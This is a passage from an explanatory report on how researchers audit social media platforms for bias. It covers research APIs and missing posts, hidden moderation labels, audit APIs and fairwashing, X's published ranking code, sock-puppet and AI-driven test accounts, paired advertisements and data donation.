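The researcher would find that politics made up 14.5% of the feed, when it really made up 20%. The same error can make a neutral algorithm look biased. If a feed showed 100 posts from each of two parties, but only 50 of the first party's posts and 80 of the second's survived, the first party's share would appear to be 38%. Comparing the surviving feed with a surviving inventory would correct this only if posts that users saw were as likely to disappear as posts they didn't see. That is doubtful, because posts that more people see probably attract more complaints.

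The size of the political gap is uncertain. Political posts made up only 9.7% of the TikTok feed, so the 53.57% is based on a few hundred posts at most. The label "political" is also narrower than it sounds, because the language model was instructed to judge whether a video presented or supported the far-right AfD, and to score videos with no reference to the party at zero. The result is therefore better evidence that AfD-related posts vanished quickly than that political posts in general did. If AfD-related posts did vanish quickly, an audit through TikTok's API after the election would have underestimated how much AfD content users saw.

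Popular videos disappeared too. Depending on the date of the check, 32.5% to 42% of the missing videos had passed 100,000 plays, and some had passed a million. TikTok's API doesn't explain why a video is missing, so researchers can't tell whether a moderator removed it or the user took it down. They therefore can't run the most direct test for bias in moderation, which is to compare how often moderators remove posts by different groups.

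Some posts never appear in the interfaces. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video, and Meta can take four days to add posts from new accounts, so anything that moderators remove before then is missing. Live streams are also missing, as are ordinary Stories, which expire after a day. Meta added highlights, the Stories that users pin to their profiles, in November 2024, though Bekavac and Mayer describe them as missing.

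Collecting posts early doesn't fully solve the problem, because the contracts require researchers to delete what the platform has deleted. Bruns and Vodden accept that ordinary people should be able to withdraw an ill-advised post, but they argue that posts by politicians and propaganda campaigns should stay in the public record.

Other teams have found faults that deletion doesn't explain. Bekavac and Mayer cite two audits of TikTok's API that found public posts and whole accounts missing without explanation. One of them, led by George Pearson, also found that the API's counts of likes and views were often well below those on the live site. TikTok acknowledges that the API's view counts can be up to ten days old. A researcher who compared new posts from two groups could mistake a delay in the count for a difference in reach.

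### The missing labels

When Instagram sends a post to a browser, it also sends internal labels that the user never sees. Bekavac and Mayer found fields whose names suggest a moderation verdict, friction that discourages sharing, reduced distribution, community fact-checking notes, and the method used to detect AI-generated images. Meta's API omits these labels, and TikTok's omits similar ones.

A researcher would need such labels to study demotion, in which a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. If posts in one dialect get half as many views as similar posts in another, the platform may have demoted them, or users may have been less interested. The difference in views alone is little more than a reason to suspect demotion. With the labels, a researcher could count how often the platform had restricted posts in each dialect and then check whether those posts broke its rules.

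Meta doesn't document the fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess their meaning from names such as "is_quiet_post". A field's presence also doesn't prove that Meta's ranking used it. Even an API that included every field would have limited use unless Meta explained them.

The interfaces also omit some labels that users can see. Democracy Reporting International found that, of the largest platforms it reviewed, only YouTube supplied data on labels for AI-generated content. TikTok and YouTube did not indicate whether an account was verified. The organisation based these findings on the platforms' documentation, not on the data researchers received.

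### Why the platforms restrict access

Companies justify the restrictions mainly on privacy grounds. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* explains that its clean room deletes data every month so that when users change who can see their posts, the change carries over to researchers. Meta says its query limits keep the system fast for everyone and protect it from being flooded. Clean rooms also address the problem exposed by the Cambridge Analytica affair, because researchers can't take the data out and pass it on.

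Bruns and Vodden consider the worry about data sharing valid but overstated, because real harm from academics sharing data has been exceptionally rare. Democracy Reporting International argues that clean rooms are disproportionate for public posts. It cites a European working group that recommended them only for high-risk data and, for public posts, an API that lets researchers store the data on their own secure systems. This seems right for posts by newspapers, parties and companies. The case for clean rooms is stronger for personal profiles, especially since Meta lowered the Library's threshold to 100 followers, which brought in many people who aren't public figures. Meta could meet both concerns by letting researchers export posts from large or institutional accounts and keeping the rest in the clean room.

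Burnat and Davidson suspect that platforms have motives other than privacy for restricting researchers. They compared data access at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024, using company policies, technical documentation and published research, and rated commercial partners' access as "extensive" on all four. If companies share data widely with business partners, privacy can't be the whole reason for restricting researchers. However, the ratings rely on documents, and the partners may get different data under stricter contracts.

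They also argue that platforms restrict access as they rely more on AI. They list eight AI launches between 2018 and 2024 and pair each with a restriction that came within six months. This is weak evidence, because these companies launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one. One of the eight supposed restrictions is Twitter's 2021 academic tier, which gave researchers far more data than they had before.

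### Views without viewers

Unlike CrowdTangle, Meta's Library does show how many times a post appeared on a screen, so a researcher can follow a group of accounts and see whether their reach changes after Meta adjusts its ranking. According to Bruns and Vodden, Fabio Giglietto, who had spotted the error in the URLs data set, wrote scripts to study how Meta's policies affected engagement with politicians' posts.

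But the view count is a single total. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing politician each have 20,000 followers, and their posts get 10,000 and 30,000 views. Ranking may have favoured the second politician, but that politician's followers may also spend more time on the app or share more posts. Meta counts repeat appearances on the same person's screen, so the 30,000 views could come from fewer people than the 10,000. Meta also gives no figure for posts with fewer than 100 views, which would include the most severely demoted posts.

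The platforms' research interfaces don't show whether a post's viewers were mostly men or women, or left-wing or right-wing. They also don't show which other posts the algorithm could have shown instead. Even a complete set of public posts, with every label and none deleted, would lack this information.

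## What is an audit API, and can its answers be trusted?

An audit API would let an auditor submit a user profile, a post or both, and receive the ranking, score or moderation decision that the live system would give. A research API instead returns posts that already exist.

The terminology isn't settled. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) use "API audit" for any audit that draws its data from a platform's API. They warn that such audits depend on what the platform decides to share. Audits that use an interface built for testing have the same limitation.

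### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 comments about Muslims and wants to know whether a filter would remove fewer of them if they were about Christians. With post data, the researcher would have to find similar comments about Christians, which would never match exactly. An audit API would let the researcher submit each comment twice, changing only the religion named. If the filter removed 80 comments in the first version and 50 in the second, the change of religion would account for the difference.

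The same method works for ranking. An auditor could submit a profile as a man's and then as a woman's, with identical follows and history, and compare the two feeds. Submitting one version twice would show how much feeds vary by chance.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. In the notes to the May 2026 version of its published code, X (2026) says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking system, which now learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. Changing a profile's stated gender might therefore have no effect, even if women and men get different posts because their histories differ. To detect that difference, the auditor would have to submit realistic histories.

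The interface would also have to cover the whole system. X retrieves a pool of posts, filters them, scores them, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and then filters again. An audit API that covered only the scoring would miss bias against a group whose posts rarely reach that stage.

### Proposals and partial examples

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) proposes testing platforms with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. The auditor needs no access to users or their personal data. The paper also predicts that a rule based on these tests would encourage platforms to show more varied content in the respect being tested.

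*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes a related test. For each input, the auditor runs both the platform's algorithm and a baseline algorithm, then fits the same kind of statistical model to the two feeds. If the fitted models differ by more than a set threshold for even one input, the platform fails. The auditor needs only the feeds, not the code, but has to choose a baseline, and that choice can decide the result, as it does for amplification ratios.

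No large social media platform is known to let outside researchers query its live feed algorithm like this. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes recommender systems, including those that deliver ads, as largely closed to inspection, so auditors have to infer how they work from how they respond to users. Some existing tools do part of the job:

- Commercial moderation services accept any text and return a decision, which is how *Lost in Moderation* could audit five of them. A platform's own filter may behave differently.
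- Advertisers can submit an ad and see who received it. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) notes that auditors often rely on these ordinary customer tools, at a substantial cost in money, effort and time.
- Since May 2026, X has published a small ranking model that anyone can run on their own inputs. It isn't the model that ranks posts on X.
- In August 2026 X introduced a tool that can tell users whether its systems have limited the visibility of their account or posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. This is a real answer from the live system, but it covers only a decision already made about the person asking.

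### Could the platform answer auditors differently?

The obvious weakness of an audit API is that the platform knows who is asking. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, point out that a bad result could bring a trial, a fine or a damaged reputation. A dishonest platform could therefore give auditors acceptable answers while leaving its users' feeds unchanged, which researchers call fairwashing. The paper's argument rests on incentives and on earlier research showing that such deception is possible, and it doesn't accuse any platform of doing it.

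Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare the remedy to mystery shopping, in which inspectors pose as ordinary customers. They imagine a regulator that can use both the platform's API and scraping. The API supplies exactly the facts the audit needs, but the platform can falsify them. Scraping, whose legality is a separate question, shows what ordinary users get, but it is slower and may not capture those facts.

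The check works only if the regulator can predict from the scraped data what the API should report. An exact prediction lets the regulator verify every answer. If the prediction is no better than a guess, the platform can choose answers that pass the audit without contradicting the scraped data.

A regulator who can predict every API answer from scraped data can also carry out the audit without the API, given enough scraped data. So a regulator who needs the API can't fully verify it and "can only blindly trust" it. Imperfect predictions may still be enough to reach a verdict, for example if the scraped data narrows the API's answer to two possibilities that both lead to the same one.

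Garcia Bourrée and colleagues illustrated the best case with a simulated video platform. A third of its 1,000 creators earned ten cents a view and the rest earned one cent. To pass the audit, the more popular of any two creators had to earn more at least 80% of the time. The true figure was 77.6%, but the platform could pass by falsifying some of the API's answers. However, the simulated website showed every video's views and pay rate, so the regulator could calculate the 77.6% whatever the API reported. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues stress that exact predictions are often possible, for instance when an API supplies a website's data in machine-readable form. They would not be possible for an audit API that returned scores or decisions no website displays.

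In another simulation, the regulator could make only about 200 queries, and the platform had falsified its answers for a fifth of the better-paid creators. When the regulator used a little over half of its queries for cross-checks, it found at least one false answer 96% of the time.

That result suggests that a verifiable API can still be worth having. Scraping everything is expensive, so a regulator could scrape only enough to check a sample of the API's answers and use the API for the rest. This works only if the platform can't tell which answers the regulator will check.

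Spot checks help least with the questions that make an audit API attractive. Real users can confirm how the platform ranked a post, but they never see how it would have ranked the same post from a different author. Pairs of matched test accounts can check some of the API's answers to such questions, but not across the whole range of real users.

The approach also assumes that the scraped data is genuine. If the platform recognised the scraper and changed those pages too, the comparison would reveal nothing. Cryptographic methods could let a platform prove that its answers are faithful. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that these methods need the platform's cooperation and have yet to be adopted, and that nobody has yet designed an audit that withstands advanced manipulation.

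### When the two sources disagree

Suppose an audit API reports that a platform recommends posts from two groups equally often. The auditor independently collects 400 posts from each group and finds that the platform recommended 136 of the first group's (34%) and 88 of the second's (22%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.0315

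The gap of 0.12 is therefore about 3.8 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one sample in 7,000. A false answer from the platform could explain the gap, but other explanations remain.

| Innocent explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Many of the posts come from the same few authors, so they aren't 400 separate cases | Repeat the calculation by author |
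| The platform changed its algorithm between the API query and the sample | Collect both on the same day |
| The people whose feeds the auditor sampled follow more accounts from the first group | Submit those people's profiles to the API |
| The platform and the auditor sort authors into groups differently | Submit the auditor's own list of authors |
| The API counts posts that are eligible for recommendation, while the auditor counts posts that appeared on a screen | Get the platform's definition and apply it to both |
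| The platform was running an experiment on some of the users | Repeat the test with other users |

The first explanation alone could be enough. If each group's 400 posts came from only 20 authors, and each author's posts tended to do well or badly together, the standard error might be twice as large, and the gap would be only 1.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

The auditor can rule out most of the other explanations by asking the API about the same 800 posts, for the same viewers, at the same time. If the API reports about 136 and 88 recommendations for the two groups, both sources are probably right and the overall rates are equal because other posts offset this difference. If it reports 112 for each group, at least 48 of its 800 answers are wrong, and the auditor can list them and ask the platform to explain.

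Even then the cause could be a mistake, as it apparently was when Facebook left half of its US users out of its URLs data set. The check is useful whether the platform is dishonest or careless.

### Reading the code instead

A platform can also publish its source code, so that outsiders can read the rules instead of testing them. X, formerly Twitter, has gone furthest. When it first released its recommender code on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk promised that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

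Readers of the published code learned that Twitter's ranking formula multiplied the predicted probability of each kind of engagement by a weight and added up the results. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the published weights made a reply worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else.

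In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the formula the most important disclosure. Twitter had to publish the formula separately because it changed the weights too often to keep them in the code. Narayanan also warned that doubling a post's score doesn't double its reach, which depends on the user, the post and how people respond.

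Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, citing users' privacy. This matters for bias because a post's score depends on the models' predictions. For example, suppose the model predicts that 10% of viewers will like each of two posts, but that 2% will reply to the first and 1% to the second. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64 and the second 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37.

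If men wrote posts like the first and women wrote posts like the second, the men's posts would score 73% higher under a formula that does not include gender. The model may be correctly predicting that people reply more to men, or it may have learned to underestimate replies to women. Nobody can tell which from the formula. Narayanan adds that training data generally affects a model's behaviour much more than the choice of algorithm.

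Bekavac and Mayer examined the version of the code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back through the code to whatever produced it. They found 13 dead ends, where working code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. All 30 ranking weights were set to zero in the code, and the real values were stored elsewhere. The code contained 36 references to settings from 2023 that the newer system no longer used, which a less careful reader could have mistaken for live rules.

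The newer code was less informative than the old in some respects. The fixed boost for subscribers was gone, but the ranking model now received each author's verification status as an input and could use it to raise or lower scores by an amount nobody outside X can see. Another part of the code could remove posts that X's language model, Grok, had labelled as spam or violent. The release didn't include Grok's instructions or define the labels, so readers couldn't check whether Grok labelled some groups' posts as spam more readily than others'.

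Grok could also label each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. X's software can count how many posts of each kind it serves to each viewer, although this feature is turned off in the published settings. Outside researchers have had to estimate these counts from test accounts and volunteers' feeds.

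X published a rewritten system in January 2026 and expanded it on 13 August, after Bekavac and Mayer had begun their work. The August release supplied much of the filtering code and the live weights, which had been one of the largest gaps in the 2025 code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, and that new authors get a bonus. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory and so a weaker source, reports that X still withheld the live model's trained parameters and Grok's instructions. The calculation for the men's and women's posts would therefore have the same difficulty.

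Published code raises the same question of trust as an audit API, because outsiders can't confirm that it is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that Musk's earlier offers of transparency fell short.

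Reading code is most useful for deciding what to test. Bekavac and Mayer turn the questions they couldn't answer from the code into a list of specific requests that researchers could make to X. For example, to find out whether paying for a verification badge still increases reach, they would ask for the scores of matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. An audit API would answer this kind of query.

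## What can researchers learn from test accounts?

No large social media platform is known to offer an audit API for its live feed, but researchers can test the feed by signing up as users. In a sock-puppet audit, they run artificial accounts and record in real time what the platform shows each one. They control how each account behaves, so they can change one thing at a time.

Researchers also don't need the company's approval to use test accounts. TikTok twice rejected applications for its Research API from KInIT, a research institute in Slovakia, taking four months to decide the first time and five the second. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes auditing as an alternative that works without the platform's cooperation, though with many extra technical difficulties.

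### How an audit works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app treats men and women differently when they behave alike.

1. They create matched accounts. Half have male profiles and half have female ones, and everything else, such as age, location and type of phone, is the same.
2. They train the accounts by having all of them follow the same people or watch the same videos, which gives the platform something to base its recommendations on.
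3. They check that the training worked. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels. They then examined about 60 videos that TikTok recommended to each account, to see whether it had picked up the account's politics.
4. They record each post in the feed, with its position and the time.
5. They compare the groups. Accounts within a group should differ only by chance, so the spread among them shows how large a gap between the groups must be to count as evidence.

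What the researchers vary determines what they can learn. If one group watches Democratic videos and another watches Republican ones, the audit measures the platform's response to behaviour. If the groups behave alike and only their profiles differ, it measures the platform's response to who the user appears to be. Morosini and colleagues write this second quantity as

effect of the profile = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

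Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are two profiles, π is the rule for how an account reacts to each post, and E is the average over many accounts.

Accounts that follow the same rule may still behave differently. If the platform shows the male accounts a few more football clips on the first day and they like some of them, the two groups' feeds will diverge. The measured effect includes this feedback.

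### Sandvig's five audit designs

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapts the audit method from studies of discrimination in housing and hiring. In a typical hiring study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. The paper describes five ways to audit an online platform.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main drawbacks |
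|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the algorithm | Complex code can't be understood just by reading it, and its behaviour depends on the data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Survey users or collect records of their normal use | No experimental control, and a varied sample is hard to recruit |
| Scraping audit | Send the platform repeated queries and save the results | No random assignment, and legal risk |
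| Sock-puppet audit | Use programs that pose as users | Deception and legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as testers | Cost |

Sweeney's 2013 study of arrest-record ads resembles a scraping audit, since it tested which ads appeared for different names. According to lecture slides by Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania research group, the gap she found between Black-sounding and white names was 25%. Simple repeated searches can also expose favouritism towards a company's own products. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in 2010 the researcher Edelman found Google Health at the top of the results for health-related searches, although Google had said it used no hard-coded rules of that kind.

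Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising of the five audit designs. They expected legal difficulties to make sock puppets impractical in many important cases, but researchers have since used them widely. The legal risk remains, since many platforms' terms forbid automated accounts. But as Sandvig and colleagues recognised, researchers can assign sock puppets traits that volunteers may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status.

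### Political skew on X

Early audits of Twitter often used fewer than ten accounts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning media and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never liked or replied to anything. A program saved each account's For You feed four times a day and collected 9.79 million posts in all.

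More than half of the posts shown to the first three groups came from accounts they didn't follow. The chronological feed can't serve as a baseline for these posts because it contains none of them, so Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts' feeds instead. They counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. For left-leaning accounts, they then calculated

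amplification of an author = ((E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

If an author appears 12 times per 1,000 posts in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and four times per 1,000 in the balanced accounts' feeds, the author's score is 13/5 − 1, or 160%. Adding 1 to each rate avoids dividing by zero when an author never appears in the balanced feeds. It also shrinks the scores of rare authors. An author who appears 0.2 times per 1,000 posts in the left-leaning feeds and never in the balanced ones scores only 20%.

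Both partisan groups saw more authors from their own side, and fewer from the other, than the balanced accounts did. The accounts that followed nobody got feeds that leaned right. That result is the most relevant to bias, because those accounts had given X no political signal, but it doesn't show the cause. X may have favoured right-leaning authors, or recommended whatever was most popular at a time when popular posts leaned right. Ye and colleagues would have needed X's inventory of available posts to tell these explanations apart.

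Morosini and colleagues ran a larger audit from 5 to 28 November 2024, with 1,120 accounts controlled by OpenAI's AI model GPT-4o. They wrote 14 personas and assigned 80 accounts to each. Each persona combined a demographic profile with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Every account browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in the For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed. The model responded to each post by liking it, following its author, reading the replies or ignoring it.

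Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feed and were 6.1% less common in the For You feed, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Change from the chronological to the For You feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
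| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

Left-leaning accounts did not see more left-leaning posts, although they should have if X were only giving users more of what they agreed with. Morosini and colleagues note that the comparison captures everything that changes when a user switches feeds. The For You feed draws on a wider pool of posts, so the skew could come from the pool or from the ranking.

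Their design also tested whether X responds to who the user appears to be. Within each persona, 20 accounts had a matching profile, and the researchers changed one trait in each of three other groups of 20: the birth date for age, the display name for gender, or the internet address for location. Averaged over all the personas, only two of 18 estimated effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome. This is weak evidence that X treats men and women alike, because X doesn't ask for a gender and may never have inferred one from the display name.

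Averages can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. When Morosini and colleagues estimated effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Other tests indicated that profile traits mattered for at least some personas, but the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. It can't reliably show which users X treated differently.

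### Political skew on TikTok

TikTok users have less control over what they see than X users, because the For You feed chooses almost every video. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested that feed from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with users' ages listed as 22 to 24. They trained three accounts as Democratic and three as Republican in each of New York, Texas and Georgia, and left three more in Georgia without political training.

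The partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. For the next six days they watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos. Three AI models then classified the politics of every video that had an English transcript, about 23% of the 176,252 different videos recommended.

Republican accounts got about 11.5% more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos favouring the other side. Most of that second gap came from videos criticising the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw and 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos supporting the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

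An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, tested whether TikTok was merely recommending popular videos. It compared the real feed with 48 simulated feeds that chose videos by measures such as likes, shares or the channel's followers. The real feed leaned further towards Republicans than every simulated feed, most of which leaned Democratic. Republican videos did better than Democratic ones on four measures, but even the best combination of these explained only 5.7% of the gap.

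This is good evidence that visible popularity doesn't explain the skew. It doesn't rule out a difference in supply or a signal that only TikTok can see, such as how long people watch before swiping. The choice of baseline also matters. Among the 50 largest channels on each side, Republican channels had more followers (a median of 1.2 million, against 709,000), but Democratic ones had published more videos (83,703, against 48,642). Weighting channels by followers would therefore give a higher expected share of Republican content than counting videos.

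The training videos may also have contributed to the difference. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, some of the difference could come from creator type rather than party. The 2025 version called the result a bias in TikTok's algorithm. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, calls it a skew in the recommendations, which fits the evidence better, and states that the data can't identify the mechanism.

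Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This agrees with the audit, but the sample wasn't representative. The year the questions covered ended some months after the audit, so respondents may have been describing changes that followed the election.

### Do the accounts behave like people?

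A feed responds to what its user does, so an account that behaves unrealistically may get an unrealistic feed. The TikTok accounts watched everything in their feeds during the six days after training, whereas a real partisan would skip some videos and linger on others. The share of political videos jumped after the training and then declined over those six days. Real users who kept choosing political videos might have seen a different pattern. Each run also ended when the accounts were a week old, so the study covers only the start of a user's time on TikTok.

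YouTube studies show how much an account's behaviour can affect an audit's conclusion. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations that could lead viewers towards alt-right channels. Haroon and colleagues later trained sock puppet accounts to represent five political positions from left to right, and found that YouTube consistently recommended videos that matched each account's position. The TikTok team's own YouTube audit, published in 2023, found a left-leaning skew in the United States, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

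Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used more realistic accounts in a 2024 study. Their bots first replayed the viewing histories of real YouTube users, so that YouTube would treat each bot like the person it copied. Some bots then watched the videos that the person watched next, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for bots that copied the people who had watched the most of it.

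Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not necessarily contradict Haroon and colleagues, who had tested whether recommendations matched a viewer's politics. Recommendations can match someone's politics and still be milder than what that person would have chosen. The newer work weakened the claim that YouTube's algorithm was pulling ordinary viewers towards extremes, at least after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. Replaying histories is limited because researchers need real people's viewing records, and the bot has to follow a rule again once the recording ends.

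Accounts driven by AI models can react to posts that nobody anticipated. Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents needn't imitate people closely, as long as each persona behaves consistently and realistically enough for X to personalise its feed. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so for both male and female profiles, so the error should largely cancel when researchers compare the two.

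The argument is strong for tests of profile traits but weaker for the comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, because those accounts had different instructions. The 80.3% increase in toxic posts for left-leaning accounts depends partly on GPT-4o's predictions of what a left-leaning American would click on. The instructions also encouraged the agents to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, which is probably more than many people do. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their accounts passive, which isolated X's response to whom an account follows but left its response to likes untested.

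### Too few accounts, and too few survivors

Feeds vary even between identical accounts. Suppose the share of political posts varies among them with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Researchers then have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups of n accounts if it is about 2.8 × 5 × √(2/n) points. That is 4.4 points with 20 accounts per group, 1.4 with 200, and over 11 with three, so an audit with only three per group would miss all but the largest differences. Prama and colleagues had two accounts on X in total. Bekavac and Mayer used one account on each of TikTok and Instagram, though only to check which posts the research APIs returned.

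Copying the same persona many times doesn't fully solve this. Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 accounts but only 14 personas, so they calculated their margins of error as if they had sampled 14 kinds of people. They estimated that toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the For You feed, with a confidence interval of 14.4% to 69.7%.

Platforms also look for bots. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 week-long runs and kept 323, or 57%. TikTok shut down some accounts, and other runs failed because of internet outages. During July and August, the Texas phones lost their connection when nobody on the team could fix them, and the team ended up with 18 weeks of data from Texas and 27 from Georgia.

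Missing accounts would distort an audit if the platform blocked one group more often than another. Ibrahim and colleagues paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, then compared equal numbers of recommendations. Morosini and colleagues, who had to recover accounts that X had locked, found no evidence that losses differed between their groups. Neither team could rule out that a platform had recognised a test account and altered its feed without blocking it.

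Auditing a phone app is more expensive than auditing a website. Morosini and colleagues could read X's feed from web pages in an automated browser. TikTok locates users by their phone's GPS and internet connection, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave each account its own Samsung phone, faked the GPS location, ran their own network servers and reset every phone to factory settings after each week. They ran no untrained accounts in New York or Texas, partly because running more phones at once would have increased the risk of detection.

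The results also go out of date quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues released a first version of the TikTok audit in January 2025, two months after they stopped collecting data, but *Nature* didn't publish it until May 2026. The paper by Morosini and colleagues is dated July 2026, some 20 months after their accounts browsed X, and by then X had published a rewritten recommendation system. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration but had to stop when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024. These audits record what the platforms did during one election, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

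### Paired advertisements

Advertising audits avoid the problem of realism because real people see the ads. In a paired-advertisement audit, researchers buy two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, that differ in one respect, such as the job advertised. The platform then reports who saw each ad. Competition from other advertisers affects both ads, so a difference in their audiences should come from how the platform, or its users, responded to the content.

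Ali and colleagues used this method in 2019 with the lumber and cashier ads that Facebook delivered to such lopsided audiences. Facebook reported viewers' gender but not their race, which the researchers inferred using public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so that Facebook's report of where viewers lived also indicated their race. They then swapped the regions to check that location wasn't causing the result. Their housing ads also reached audiences with different racial mixes, even though the targeting was the same.

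A skewed audience for a job ad isn't always evidence of unfairness, since fewer women than men may be qualified for lumber work. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) dealt with this by pairing ads for the same kind of job at two companies. For example, the researchers advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, where many more are women. The qualifications are similar, so any difference in the audience's gender must have some other cause. They found such differences on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

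Researchers can also use paired ads to test whether Meta keeps the promise in its 2022 housing settlement to match an ad's audience to the people eligible to see it, but they have to rely on Meta's own report of who saw the ads. Corpus and Koenecke faced a similar problem with Google, which shows auditors how many viewers it has labelled "unknown" but not whether those viewers are men or women.

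## What can volunteers' own feeds and data show?

Volunteers can give researchers details that Google's ad reports leave out, including the viewer's gender. Their feeds also reflect years of real use, which test accounts can only imitate. Researchers can ask volunteers for copies of their platform data, record what appears on their screens, or change their feeds and measure the effect.

### Donating a data file

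Data donation relies on GDPR rights that lawmakers created for other purposes. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Article 20 lets them pass it on to someone else. Users don't have to give a reason for their request, so a platform can't refuse because it dislikes the research. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos et al., 2020) sets out how social scientists could use data obtained this way.

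A donation usually goes like this:

1. The volunteer asks the platform for the file. The law allows the platform a month, but large platforms often take a few days.
2. The volunteer downloads the file before it expires. In May 2024 this meant within four days for Facebook and Instagram and seven for YouTube.
3. Software on the volunteer's own device opens the file, picks out the parts the study needs and removes private details.
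4. The volunteer looks through what is left, deletes anything they don't want to share, and consents. Only then does the software send the data to the researchers.

Several free tools handle the last two steps. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. OSD2F was an early general-purpose tool. Port and the Data Donation Module let researchers specify which parts of a file to extract. ChatDashboard handles WhatsApp chats, and Dona handles messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues built CANDOR for studies that need the words or images themselves. It lets volunteers choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to share.

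Donated data can reveal unequal treatment that public posts can't. NORC, a US research organisation, used it to find that Black, Latino, lower-income and rural respondents saw a disproportionate number of food and drink ads. It also found that 10% of users saw about half of all the gambling content on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, which an average would hide. Neither finding shows whether the advertisers targeted those people or the platforms chose them, since a user's file doesn't record the auction behind each ad.

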